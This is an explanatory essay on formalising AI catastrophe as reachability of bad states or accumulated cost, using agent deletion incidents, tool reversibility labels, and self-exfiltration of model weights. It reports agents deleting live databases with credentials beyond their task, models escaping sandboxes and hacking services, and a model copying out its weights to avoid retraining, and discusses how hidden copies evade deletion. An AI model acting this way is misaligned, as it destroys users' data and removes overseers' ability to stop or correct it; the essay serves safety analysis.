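# Modeling AI catastrophe as an irreversible bad state or as accumulating damage

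## States, costs and specifications

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement, called its specification. To verify that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe, someone must first define a catastrophe formally. Two common ways are to name a bad state of the world and bound the probability of ever reaching it, or to choose a measure of damage and bound its total. Both are older than today's AI systems. Researchers now apply them to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email, databases and payment systems.

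Getting the specification right is hard. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behavior in agents, and identifies specification as the bottleneck. Language models that translated plain English into a formal planning language kept the meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of cases, though this result comes from a single benchmark, and the survey gives most of its main claims the lowest grade of certainty. Deciding what to ask for, which comes before any translation, is also difficult.

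### One agent, two harms

An agent that answers a company's mail, tidies its customer database and buys computing time could do harm in two ways. It might delete records that nobody can restore, or it might overspend a little every day in purchases too small to attract attention.

Harms much like these have already happened, if the people involved are right about the causes. In September 2026 a developer reported that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent was clearing out a test copy of the project when it followed 614 folders that were really pointers to the working files. It had completed ten earlier tasks in the same job without trouble. The agent also wiped the copies stored in Git, the version-control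 system, which could then list thousands of file names but not restore their contents.

The overspending case is milder. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* that Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, checked his phone at dinner and found that a weekend of coding with an agent had cost him $1,000. His account automatically charged his card whenever the balance ran out, so the spending continued without anyone asking for his approval.

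A formal statement of catastrophe should specify whether the agent ever enters the state in which the deletion has happened. No single step of the overspending is the catastrophe, so for that case the statement should measure the total amount overspent.

Whether a deletion counts as an irreversible bad state depends on how that state is defined, and no formalism settles the definition. A Swedish newspaper reported that an agent had erased the final cut of a whole season of a television show, with no hope of recovery. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, adds that the broadcaster denied that an agent had acted independently and blamed a failed backup. The raw footage survives, so the crew can cut the season again. The crew is therefore in the bad state if it is defined as losing the finished season, but not if it is defined as the season never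 being able to air.

### The model underneath

Both kinds of specification use the same model, the Markov decision process (MDP):

$$\mathcal{M} = (S, A, P, s_0)$$

*S* is the set of states, *A* is the set of actions, and *s*₀ is the starting state. *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a*, taken in state *s*, leads to state *s*′. For example, from the same state, the office agent's action "remove duplicate records" might produce a tidy database with probability 0.9999 and a ruined one with probability 0.0001.

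A policy π is the rule by which the agent picks its actions, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that it picks *a* in state *s*. A trajectory is one complete run:

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

The horizon *H* is the number of steps over which the specification applies. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain in which every trajectory has a definite probability. Gross et al. (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, call this an induced Markov chain. A verifier who does not trust the policy can instead look for the worst value over all policies.

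A Markov model assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that matters. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it out. No single step is unsafe, but together they leak confidential information. The paper's states record the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Even so, a statistical test rejected the Markov assumption. The model predicted the next state correctly 75.3% of the time from the present state alone, and 83.6% of the time with three steps of memory. The gap made little difference to how the paper used the model, since a version with two steps of memory caught exactly the same share of violations.

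### The chance of reaching a bad state

Let *B* be the set of bad states, for instance every state in which the records are gone. A reachability specification has the form

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\left(s_t \in B \text{ for some } t \le H\right) \le \delta$$

The left side is the reachability probability, the chance that a run enters a bad state at least once within the horizon. The bound δ is the highest such probability the company will tolerate.

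Suppose each step of the office agent's work carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of deletion, regardless of what came before. The probability that the agent gets through 1,000 steps without a deletion is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so the chance of at least one deletion is about 9.5%. If the company tolerates only a 1% chance, it can limit this agent to about 100 steps, or run all 1,000 with an agent that is ten times safer at each step.

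When a model treats catastrophe as an irreversible state, the estimated risk depends heavily on the time horizon. Dhodapkar and Pishori ran an agent 357 times on 40 simulated office tasks and sorted every moment into five levels of risk, the last of which, "violated", is an absorbing state (no action leads out of it). In their model, every agent eventually violates safety if it runs forever. This follows from how they defined the states and doesn't help anyone decide which agent to deploy, so they estimate the chance of a violation within the next five steps instead. In communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level of risk had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% from any level. The 85% figure may be too high, because the labels depend on which tool the agent used, not on what it wrote in the email, and they count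 all 100 communication runs as violations even though some of those emails may have been harmless.

Reachability probabilities are also awkward to optimize. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) notes that most researchers replace them with something easier, such as the expected number of steps spent in a bad state. That number is never smaller than the reachability probability, so keeping it below a limit keeps the probability below the same limit, though the constraint is sometimes stricter than necessary. For the office agent, if each deletion counts as one bad step, the expected number is 0.1 and the reachability probability is 0.095, which is close enough to use one in place of the other.

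### How much damage builds up

For the overspending, let *c* be the damage done in one step, a number that is never negative. The accumulated cost of a trajectory is the sum of the damage over all its steps:

$$C(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Suppose each step wastes $1 with probability one half, independently of the others. Over 1,000 steps the total could be anything from $0 to $1,000, so whoever writes the specification has to choose which feature of this random total to bound.

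The usual choice is the expected cost, the average total over many runs:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C(\tau)] \le L$$

The office agent's expected total damage is $500. Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of this form to the fact that expected cost has the same mathematical structure as the expected reward these systems already maximize, so the same algorithms can handle both. But this form only loosely limits the damage in any one run, and nearly half of all runs will cost more than $500. The standard version also discounts, multiplying the damage at step *t* by γ*ᵗ* for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, the expected total drops from $500 to about $50, and a dollar wasted at the last step counts for less than a hundredth of a cent, which makes discounting an odd way to measure slow harm.

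A company that cares about single runs can bound the exceedance probability, the chance that a run's total passes a limit *L*:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\left(C(\tau) > L\right) \le \delta$$

The standard deviation of the office agent's total is about $16, so $550 is more than three standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of exceeding it is about 0.07%. Setting δ to zero would be too strict, because the only limit this agent is certain to stay within is $1,000, the total if it wastes a dollar at every step. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, call such worst-case analysis unreasonably pessimistic, since it must include the case where a fair coin never lands heads.

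Exceedance has a blind spot of its own. A run that costs $551 and a run that costs $5 million both count as one breach. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average damage in a chosen worst share *p* of cases, such as the worst 1%. Let *v* be the smallest amount that the cost exceeds with probability at most *p*. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_p(C) = \frac{1}{p}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[C \cdot \mathbf{1}\{C > v\}\big] + \big(p - \Pr[C > v]\big)\, v\Big)$$

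where the indicator **1**{*C* > *v*} is 1 when the cost exceeds *v* and 0 otherwise. This is Křetínský and Meggendorfer's definition with the sign turned around, because they work with payoffs, where low numbers are the bad ones. At *p* = 1 it is just the expected cost.

The last term matters when the cost comes in lumps. Suppose the company values its records at $5,000 and charges the agent once if it deletes them. Then 9.5% of runs cost $5,000 and the rest cost nothing, so *v* is zero. Averaging every run that costs *v* or more would include all of them and give $476. The formula correctly averages over only the worst 20%, combining the 9.5% of runs with a deletion with enough harmless runs to make up the rest, and gives about $2,380.

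With that price on the records, all three measures apply to both harms over 1,000 steps:

| | Deletion, valued at $5,000 | Overspending |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $476 | $500 |
| Chance of passing $550 | 9.5% | 0.07% |
| CVaR, worst 1% | $5,000 | $542 |

The overspending is slightly worse by expected cost, but the deletion is about nine times worse by CVaR. The $5,000 price is invented, and a different one would change these results, but the reversal is typical of rare, large losses. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a loss of size *C* with small probability ε adds only about ε*C* to the average, so the average can look acceptable even when the loss would be ruinous.

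Their own system uses the accumulated-cost form. It scores the risk of each of an agent's actions and subtracts the total from a single budget for the whole task. Before each action, it samples possible outcomes and checks whether the bad tail of the next step's cost fits within the remaining budget. Its tail measure is related to CVaR and gives more weight to worse outcomes. With the model Llama3-70B, one class of attacks succeeded 87.75% of the time without a defense and 43.50% of the time with this one, which is a real improvement but far from a guarantee. A step can pass the check and still carry a small chance of exceeding the budget, and these chances add up over many steps, as the deletion example shows.

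### Safety properties and bad prefixes

Computer scientists have studied requirements of the form "this never happens" since long before language models. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set *P* of infinite runs, the acceptable ones, and call it a safety property if

$$\forall \sigma \notin P \;\; \exists i \;\; \forall \beta : \; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

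where σ*ᵢ* is the first *i* states of the run σ, and β is any continuation. Whenever a run breaks the property, in other words, some finite beginning of it has already done so, and nothing that follows can repair it. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls that beginning a bad prefix. The bad thing must be beyond remedy, and there must be an identifiable point at which it happens. "Every customer eventually gets a reply" fails this test, because after any finite wait the reply may still come. Alpern and Schneider call such a requirement a liveness property. Add a deadline and it becomes a safety property, since the run is bad as soon as the deadline passes.

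"The agent never deletes the records" is a safety property, and its bad prefix ends with the deletion. "The total never passes $550" is also a safety property, and its bad prefix ends with the 551st dollar. Tripakis gives a similar example, a voltage that must never exceed a fixed level. But the 551st dollar did no more harm than the 550th, and there is an identifiable point only because somebody chose a limit.

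No single run can violate a bound on an average or a probability. *Probably Safe or Live* (2014) extends the definitions to probabilities by considering the whole branching tree of possible runs instead of a single run. An upper bound on the probability of reaching a state then counts as a safety property, because if the true probability is above the bound, a finite depth of the tree is enough to show it.

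A modeler can treat gradual damage as a bad state, like a deletion, by setting a limit on it, and can treat a deletion as a cost by assigning it a numerical penalty. The remaining questions are which harms really fit each form and what is lost in converting a harm from one form to the other.

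## Irreversible actions as absorbing states

A deletion seems to fit the bad-state form better than overspending does, because nobody can take it back. The usual way to express this in an MDP is an absorbing state, one that no action leaves:

$$P(s \mid s, a) = 1 \quad \text{for every } a \in A$$

A single absorbing state rarely describes what happens to the office agent. After deleting the customer records, it goes on answering mail and buying computing time. The world keeps changing, and only the absence of the records stays fixed. A closed set describes this better. A set of states *C* is closed if no action leads out of it:

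$$\sum_{s' \in C} P(s' \mid s, a) = 1 \quad \text{for every } s \in C \text{ and } a \in A$$

An absorbing state is then a closed set with one member.

A set of states is absorbing only if no available action can lead out of it, including actions the agent rarely chooses. *On reachability of Markov decision processes* (2023) uses a weaker condition, that one particular policy never leaves the set. If an agent's records are missing and its policy never opens the backup folder, it will stay in the states without records forever, even if a single command would restore them. The agent's failure to recover therefore doesn't show that recovery was impossible.

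### Bad, permanent, or merely on record

People use "irreversible" loosely, so it helps to distinguish four cases. The first is temporary harm, as when the agent locks everyone out of the database for an hour. The second is a permanent change that does no harm. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) points out that the tokens and time an agent has used can't be recovered, but leaves them out of its model because they don't affect what the agent should undo. The third is permanent harm, such as destroying the only copy of the records. The fourth is a permanent record of an event that can itself be reversed, such as a log entry showing a deletion, which remains even if someone restores the records.

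The log entry causes the most confusion, because a modeler can add one to any model. Let *E* be the set of steps that count as the event. The modeler adds a flag *f* to the state, which starts at 0 and follows the rule

$$f_{t+1} = \max\big(f_t,\ \mathbf{1}\{(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \in E\}\big)$$

The flag switches to 1 when the event happens and never switches back, so the states with *f* = 1 form a closed set under every policy. This is true whether the event is the deletion, the one-hour lockout or the sending of a birthday card. In a model with such a flag, absorption only means that the modeler chose to record the event.

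Verifiers do something similar whenever they compute a reachability probability. *J-P* (2024), a technical report on MDPs, defines this probability by adding a dead-end state and redirecting every exit from the target states to it. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) assumes, without loss of generality, that the target is absorbing. Both steps are valid because nothing that happens after the first visit can change whether it took place, but neither is evidence that reaching the target is irreversible in the real world.

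Suppose that each step of normal work carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a lockout, and that each lockout has a 1 in 10 chance of ending at every step. Over 1,000 steps, the probability of at least one lockout is 9.5%, the same as for the deletion. But at step 1,000, the probability that the company is locked out is only about 0.1%, while the probability that its records are missing is still 9.5%. To treat the two harms differently, the company has to model recovery and bound something other than the chance of ever entering the bad state, such as the time spent there.

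Dhodapkar and Pishori's model has such flags, because its records of the data an agent has read and the tools it has used can never decrease. An agent that has read a password counts as exposed to it from then on, even if the company changes the password a minute later. Dhodapkar and Pishori declare the "violated" level absorbing because "you cannot unleak data or unsend an email". That is a good reason if the email leaked something, but the run also stays in "violated" forever if the email was harmless.

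### Who can undo it, how, and by when

In classical planning, as *POLAR* (2026) summarizes it, an action is reversible if some sequence of actions restores the state that came before it. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) explains that this matters because irreversible actions can lead to dead ends, from which the goal cannot be reached. The definition does not specify who must perform the restoring actions.

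*Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022), a thesis on verification, makes this explicit with two players who move through the same graph. A set of states is closed for player 1 if none of player 1's moves leads out and player 2 always has a move that stays inside. Player 2 can keep the game inside the set forever, but may also be able to leave. If the office agent is player 1 and the database administrator is player 2, the states without records can be closed for the agent even though the administrator, who holds the key to the backups, can leave them by restoring the records. Whether the deletion is irreversible then depends on which players the model includes, and on whether the administrator notices and acts.

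Undoing an action can also cost more than it is worth. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, distinguish weak reversibility, where each outcome can be undone if events go well, from strong reversibility, where a plan guarantees the return. Their example is a shopping agent for which every action costs 1, except returning an item, which costs 10. Suppose the agent has placed an order and the user wants the item back in the cart. Before shipping, the agent can cancel, search again and add the item again, for a total of 3. After shipping, it has to return the item instead of cancelling, which raises the total to 12.

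Those costs assume that all goes well. The item may become unavailable before the agent gets it into the cart, and then the agent has to search again, perhaps many times. If every possible outcome eventually occurs, the agent will succeed, but the worst-case cost has no upper limit. The planning models that Canonaco and colleagues use contain no probabilities. An MDP does, so it can be used to calculate an average cost, which is finite here. If adding the item works half the time, undoing a shipped order has an average cost of 14.

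A deletion may not become irreversible until the last backup expires. In its documentation page *Backups*, the cloud provider Railway lists daily backups that last 6 days, weekly ones that last 27 and monthly ones that last 89. The state in a Markov model of a deletion must therefore include the time left before the last good copy expires. While a good copy exists, the company is in a bad state that it can leave. If nobody notices the deletion before the last copy expires, the company enters a closed set, even if the agent does nothing that day.

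Researchers also disagree about what counts as undoing an action that other people have seen. Zhai and colleagues classify an agent's actions as those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those for which the agent can only compensate, and those that are irreversible. They put a sent email among the compensable actions because the agent can send a correction. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classify the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if someone can delete the stored message. Zhai and colleagues ask whether the user can still get an acceptable result, while Waghmare and Sufi ask whether the recipient can stop knowing what the email contained.

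On a public ledger such as a blockchain, the record of a harm can be permanent even when the harm can be repaired. Yin (2026), in *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions*, notes that nobody can roll back a finalized transaction unless the ledger reorganizes. In one case, an agent's software misreported a successful transaction as a failure, and the retry swapped 200 USDT, a token pegged to the dollar, a second time. The user could reverse most of the loss with a third transaction, but would pay fees and bear any change in the exchange rate, and all three transactions would stay on the ledger permanently.

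### Five classes for 536 tools

In a paper dated November 17, 2026, Waghmare and Sufi turned these distinctions into a labeling scheme and applied it to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. A label describes a call that succeeds as requested, so it covers an agent that deletes the wrong thing but not a tool that malfunctions.

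In this scheme, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if three conditions hold: someone recorded that state in full, whoever is acting can already write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

The table lists the five classes, the number of tools in each, and how often a reviewer chose the same class when checking a sample of the labels.

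| Class | What recovery takes | Tools | Reviewer agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, since nothing outside changed | 333 | 28 of 34 |
| Restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state | 31 | 1 of 31 |
| Compensable | A known further step to an acceptable equivalent, at a bounded cost | 18 | 5 of 16 |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | 39 | 11 of 33 |
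| Irreversible | Nothing recalls it or makes up for it | 115 | 30 of 34 |

Most tools only read things. Of the 203 that change something, 115 (57%) are labeled irreversible. This percentage doesn't measure how often agents do irreversible things, because Waghmare and Sufi label each tool by the most serious thing it can do. A tool that usually makes harmless changes can still be labeled irreversible. They drafted the labels with AI assistance.

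The review of those labels is weak. Sufi, one of the two authors, did the review and approved an AI's proposals in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. Only 75 ratings matched the draft labels, while 67 were stricter and 6 were more lenient. Waghmare and Sufi say this isn't independent agreement, and they decline to treat the match rate as a measure of accuracy. If Sufi's ratings are scaled up to all 536 tools, about 31% fall in the irreversible class instead of 21%, though part of that increase comes from only three tools in the "no effect" sample.

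The restorable class almost disappeared under Sufi's ratings, which moved 15 of its 31 tools to compensable, 10 to hard to recover and 5 to irreversible. The reasons for the disagreement included different assumptions about whether outsiders had seen the change, who could carry out the recovery and whether to count possible failures. Until someone settles those assumptions, a tool's name doesn't determine its class. Even closing a browser tab proved ambiguous when Waghmare and Sufi tested it. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored unsaved text in a richer editor.

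### Undoing one change and destroying another

The same paper includes recovery experiments on small synthetic files. A program made the agent's edit, and in some trials a second writer then changed the file. A recovery procedure then tried to remove the agent's edit. The simplest procedure restored a saved copy of the whole file. This recovered the exact original when nobody else had changed the file, but in all eight trials with a second writer, it erased that writer's changes.

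More careful procedures did better. One restored the saved copy only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit. It preserved the later work every time, but also left the agent's edit in place. Another compared and merged the original, the agent's version and the current version. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later one in all four trials where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits touched the same line, it left the file unchanged.

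A database test gave an even clearer result. The agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo procedure then deleted the table. The database matched its state before the agent acted, so the reversal was perfect by the planning definition, but the other person's row was gone. A better target for the undo is the state the world would now be in if the agent had not acted, which differs from the starting state once anyone else makes changes. The experiments are too small and artificial to show how often this happens. One writer's changes were also always complete before the recovery began, and simultaneous edits could only make recovery harder.

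Researchers had been training agents to avoid irreversible changes for years before this, and Waghmare and Sufi point to two precedents. In 2017, Eysenbach and colleagues had an agent learn a second policy for returning to its starting point, called a reset policy, and used it to keep the agent out of states it could not reliably leave. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalizes an agent for cutting off states it could otherwise have reached. Comparing against this baseline, rather than requiring a return to the start, avoids penalizing the agent for changes that would have happened anyway.

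Later methods for tool-using agents mostly intervene while the agent is running. *POLAR* describes two systems that borrow from database transactions. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of a workflow and runs those actions in reverse order if the workflow fails. STRATUS records the agent's actions so that a separate undo agent can revert them. *POLAR*'s own system searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse a call and blocks calls that score too low. All three are limited by the quality of their undo steps, and the example of the deleted row shows how a step that looks correct can fail.

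### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credentials problem during a routine task in the company's test environment. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and that the company's live database was gone in about nine seconds. The agent had used an access token it found on the user's machine.

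The loss looked permanent because PocketOS's backups were on the same volume and were deleted with it. According to a copy of the founder's post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the newest recoverable backup was three months old, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway, the cloud provider, still had not given him an answer about recovery. Railway's first messages suggested that it could not restore the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

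Railway then restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting the founder. Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, whether or not the customer has set up any backups. The agent's command had also made the backups look unavailable in the customer's interface. Abdelwahab writes that a deletion through this route took effect immediately, "with no way to undo it", but only the customer was unable to undo it; Railway could. The same deletion through Railway's website could have been undone within 48 hours, and Railway has since added that window to the route the agent used.

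A modeler who knew only what PocketOS knew would have wrongly marked the state after the deletion as absorbing. A state is absorbing only if no action by anyone leads out of it, so a single copy that nobody mentioned is enough to refute the label. Which bad state PocketOS entered depends on the definition, as it did with the television show. If the bad state is "the live database is missing", PocketOS entered it and left again. If it is "the records are lost for good", PocketOS never entered it. If it is "customers go a day without their bookings", PocketOS entered it and no backup could repair the damage, because restoring the data did not undo the 30 hours of disruption the founder counted. A "has deleted the database" flag would equal 1 under all three definitions.

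Wrongly marking a state as absorbing exaggerates how long the harm lasts. Counting on a rescue that isn't available is more dangerous, and the PocketOS story may have encouraged that mistake. In a later thread on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked for the same kind of rescue after a database command wiped a company's bookings and financial records. According to a reply, Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a whole volume, not commands run inside a working database, and Railway could not roll those commands back without the customer's own backups. The customer had saved a raw copy of the database files and was still trying to recover the records from it when the thread closed.

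In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, another customer, denseflux, reported that an agent had overwritten a live database on Railway's hobby plan, for which backups were not available. These customers lost much the same thing as PocketOS, with the same provider, but the command that destroyed the data and the customer's plan differed. A model with only one "database gone" state would treat all three losses alike.

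### What no backup recalls

If the PocketOS agent had published the rental companies' customer data instead of deleting it, Railway's backups would all have been intact but would not have helped. A backup can restore lost data, but a company has no way to take disclosed data back from the people who have it. Waghmare and Sufi account for this in their rules, which let a company move an action to a less serious class if it saves the earlier state first, unless the action is a disclosure.

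A flag is also most useful here, because it can record the risk before the harm occurs. Waghmare and Sufi's software includes a guard that records whether the agent has read any data in the current session. Once the agent has read data, the guard treats any attempt to send something to an unapproved destination as irreversible and requests a person's approval first. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs and found 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. The guard would have requested approval at that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that requests approval before the agent changes anything. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the guard would have requested approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule. It would have caught the 11 extra attacks only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible way of leaking data, and a replay can't show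 what the agent would have done after a refusal.

Even a disclosure does not always cause permanent harm. If an agent leaks a password, the company can change it so that the old one is of little use, but it can't change a customer's leaked date of birth. Self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to a server outside its developer's control, is more like leaking the date of birth, because the developer can't make the copied weights useless by changing its own copy.

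## Self-exfiltration as a bad state

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Whether copying them counts as self-exfiltration depends on who controls the machine they go to. Control means the power to stop the model, so a rented server counts as controlled if the developer can shut the model down there. If *k*(*s*) is the number of uncontrolled machines that hold a full copy in state *s*, the bad states are

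$$B = \{\, s \in S : k(s) \ge 1 \,\}$$

The definition does not depend on motive. In 2023 Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligent systems, pointed out that a model might exfiltrate itself because it disregards its developer's wishes or because somebody instructed it to. Both runs end in *B*. A run in which a thief copies the weights also ends in *B*, so a modeler who wants to exclude theft has to record in the state who made the copy.

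### Which event to name

Several things usually have to happen before a copy of a model is running elsewhere. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) splits replication into stages, such as obtaining the weights, running them on new machines and obtaining resources, and tests models on each separately. A developer could also treat an earlier event as the bad state, such as the agent leaving its sandbox (the isolated environment it is supposed to stay in) or reaching the internet.

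The choice can decide whether a system passes. Suppose that an agent escapes its sandbox in 2% of training runs, that 1 in 10 escapes reaches the internet, that 1 in 100 of those gets the weights out, and that half of those end with a working copy elsewhere. These numbers are invented, but they show how far apart the answers can be:

| Bad state | Chance per run | Chance of at least one in 1,000 runs |
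|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves its sandbox | 2% | almost 100% |
| The agent reaches the internet | 0.2% | 86% |
| The weights leave | 0.002% | 2% |
| A copy runs elsewhere | 0.001% | 1% |

With the same model and safeguards, a company that tolerates a 5% chance of reaching the bad state fails if it defines that state as the model leaving its sandbox or reaching the internet, but passes if it defines it as the model copying out its weights or running a working copy elsewhere.

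Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show the same problem in practice. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in July, models in an internal cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the models hacked four other services.

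In the smaller September incident, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI described the pause in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI investigated and closed the gap. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case, its evidence-based argument that the work was safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring did detect the access.

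If the bad state is defined as having internet access, OpenAI's model entered it in September and the company reversed this. The bad state could instead be defined as a copy of the weights existing on an outside machine, but neither IANS nor EconoTimes reports that this happened.

Sandbox escapes seem to be common. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from testing environments. Even if the state's count is right and no weights left in any of the incidents, that record would not be very reassuring about the risk of losing weights in future escapes. If the incidents were independent and carried the same risk, 80 escapes without a loss would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a chance as high as 3.7% of losing the weights in each escape.

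After the July incident, people who follow AI safety argued online about whether the weights had left too. Some wanted OpenAI to demonstrate that no copy was running on somebody else's computer. Others replied that the machines holding the weights are probably separate from those on which agents run code, and better guarded, so the escape hardly changed the odds:

$$\Pr(\text{weights left} \mid \text{escape}) \approx \Pr(\text{weights left})$$

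Nobody in the discussion produced evidence that the weights had been exfiltrated, but some of the reassurance rested on guesses about how OpenAI arranges its machines. OpenAI's statement that the models compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure makes the approximation less reliable, though it doesn't show that those parts held any weights. The people asking for proof had the stronger argument, because a low prior probability of exfiltration doesn't justify skipping an investigation, even if it makes a clean result likely.

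One participant raised a case that the definition of *B* misses, in which the weights stay where they are but the program that runs the agent moves elsewhere and keeps using the model. Then *k* is zero, even though an agent is running that the developer did not authorize and may not know about. A developer worried about this needs a second bad state to cover it.

A model can also transfer weights without getting a working copy to run. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) describes tests in which the research group Palisade told models to break into deliberately vulnerable computers and set up a working model there. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4.5 transferred the weights in 86% of its runs, but the copy answered requests in only 16%. Palisade counted only the 16% as successes, which is reasonable for measuring whether a model can replicate.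 A developer with secret weights should count the 86%, because anyone who finds the files can run the model later.

### Can anyone get every copy back?

Leike argued in 2023 that exfiltration is probably impossible to reverse. A developer can stop a model on its own servers, but to stop one on someone else's, it depends on owners or administrators who may not answer or cooperate. Meanwhile, the model or anyone else with the files can easily make copies and backups. The developer would have to find and secure every copy to undo the exfiltration.

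If Leike is right, *B* is a closed set, or close to one. After self-exfiltration, one overlooked backup is enough to make the loss permanent, whereas in the PocketOS deletion an overlooked backup made the loss reversible.

Palisade's study partly supports the premise that copying is easy. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy of itself in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse, and Claude Opus 4.6 installed a different model in 81%. Min (2026) reports in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that in one run, a Qwen model spread across computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

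But Air and colleagues planted flaws in the targets, left out the defenses a real company would have, and told the agents which machine to attack. The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen because they had no access to their own weights. Qwen's weights are public, so *k* was already large before the experiment. The study is therefore good evidence about copying after the weights are out, but weak evidence about whether a closed model could get its own weights out.

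It also measured whether a model can replicate if it tries (capability), not whether it tries (propensity). In an MDP, the transition probabilities *P* reflect capability and the policy π reflects propensity. A deployed model's reachability probability depends on both, but a verifier who takes the worst case over all policies ignores propensity. The evidence on propensity is mixed. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then exfiltrated its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Air and colleagues also report that no model tried to replicate spontaneously in the AI Security Institute's tests, although measured capability was 60% in 2025, up from 5% in 2023.

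Leike's argument assumes that copies are hard to find, which makes it much stronger for stored copies than for running ones. A running copy of a large model needs powerful processors and leaves traces such as large file transfers and unusual computing loads. Air and colleagues accept that defenders could detect it in principle, but note that legitimate AI work leaves similar traces. They also note that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. That median comes from ordinary break-ins, and a company may notice sooner if someone is using its most expensive machines. A copy stored on a disk needs no special hardware and does nothing that anyone could notice.

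A simple model combines these premises. Suppose that each outside copy produces another at rate λ and that people find and delete each copy at rate μ, independently of the rest. Starting from *k* copies, the probability that all of them eventually disappear is

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\mu}{\lambda}\right)^{k}\right)$$

which is a standard result for such processes. If people delete copies at least as fast as the copies multiply, every copy eventually disappears. If copying is twice as fast as deletion, a single copy and its descendants disappear with probability one half, but for ten copies the probability is about 1 in 1,000.

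In this model *B* is not closed, though each new copy makes it harder to leave. A stored backup that nobody can find would make *B* closed, because its deletion rate is zero and *k* could then never return to zero. The developer would also have trouble telling whether it had deleted every copy or missed a hidden one, at least until somebody started the hidden copy.

Nobody has a trustworthy value for μ. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. It also reports that even models running where they should have no single kill switch, because powerful systems run across many computers.

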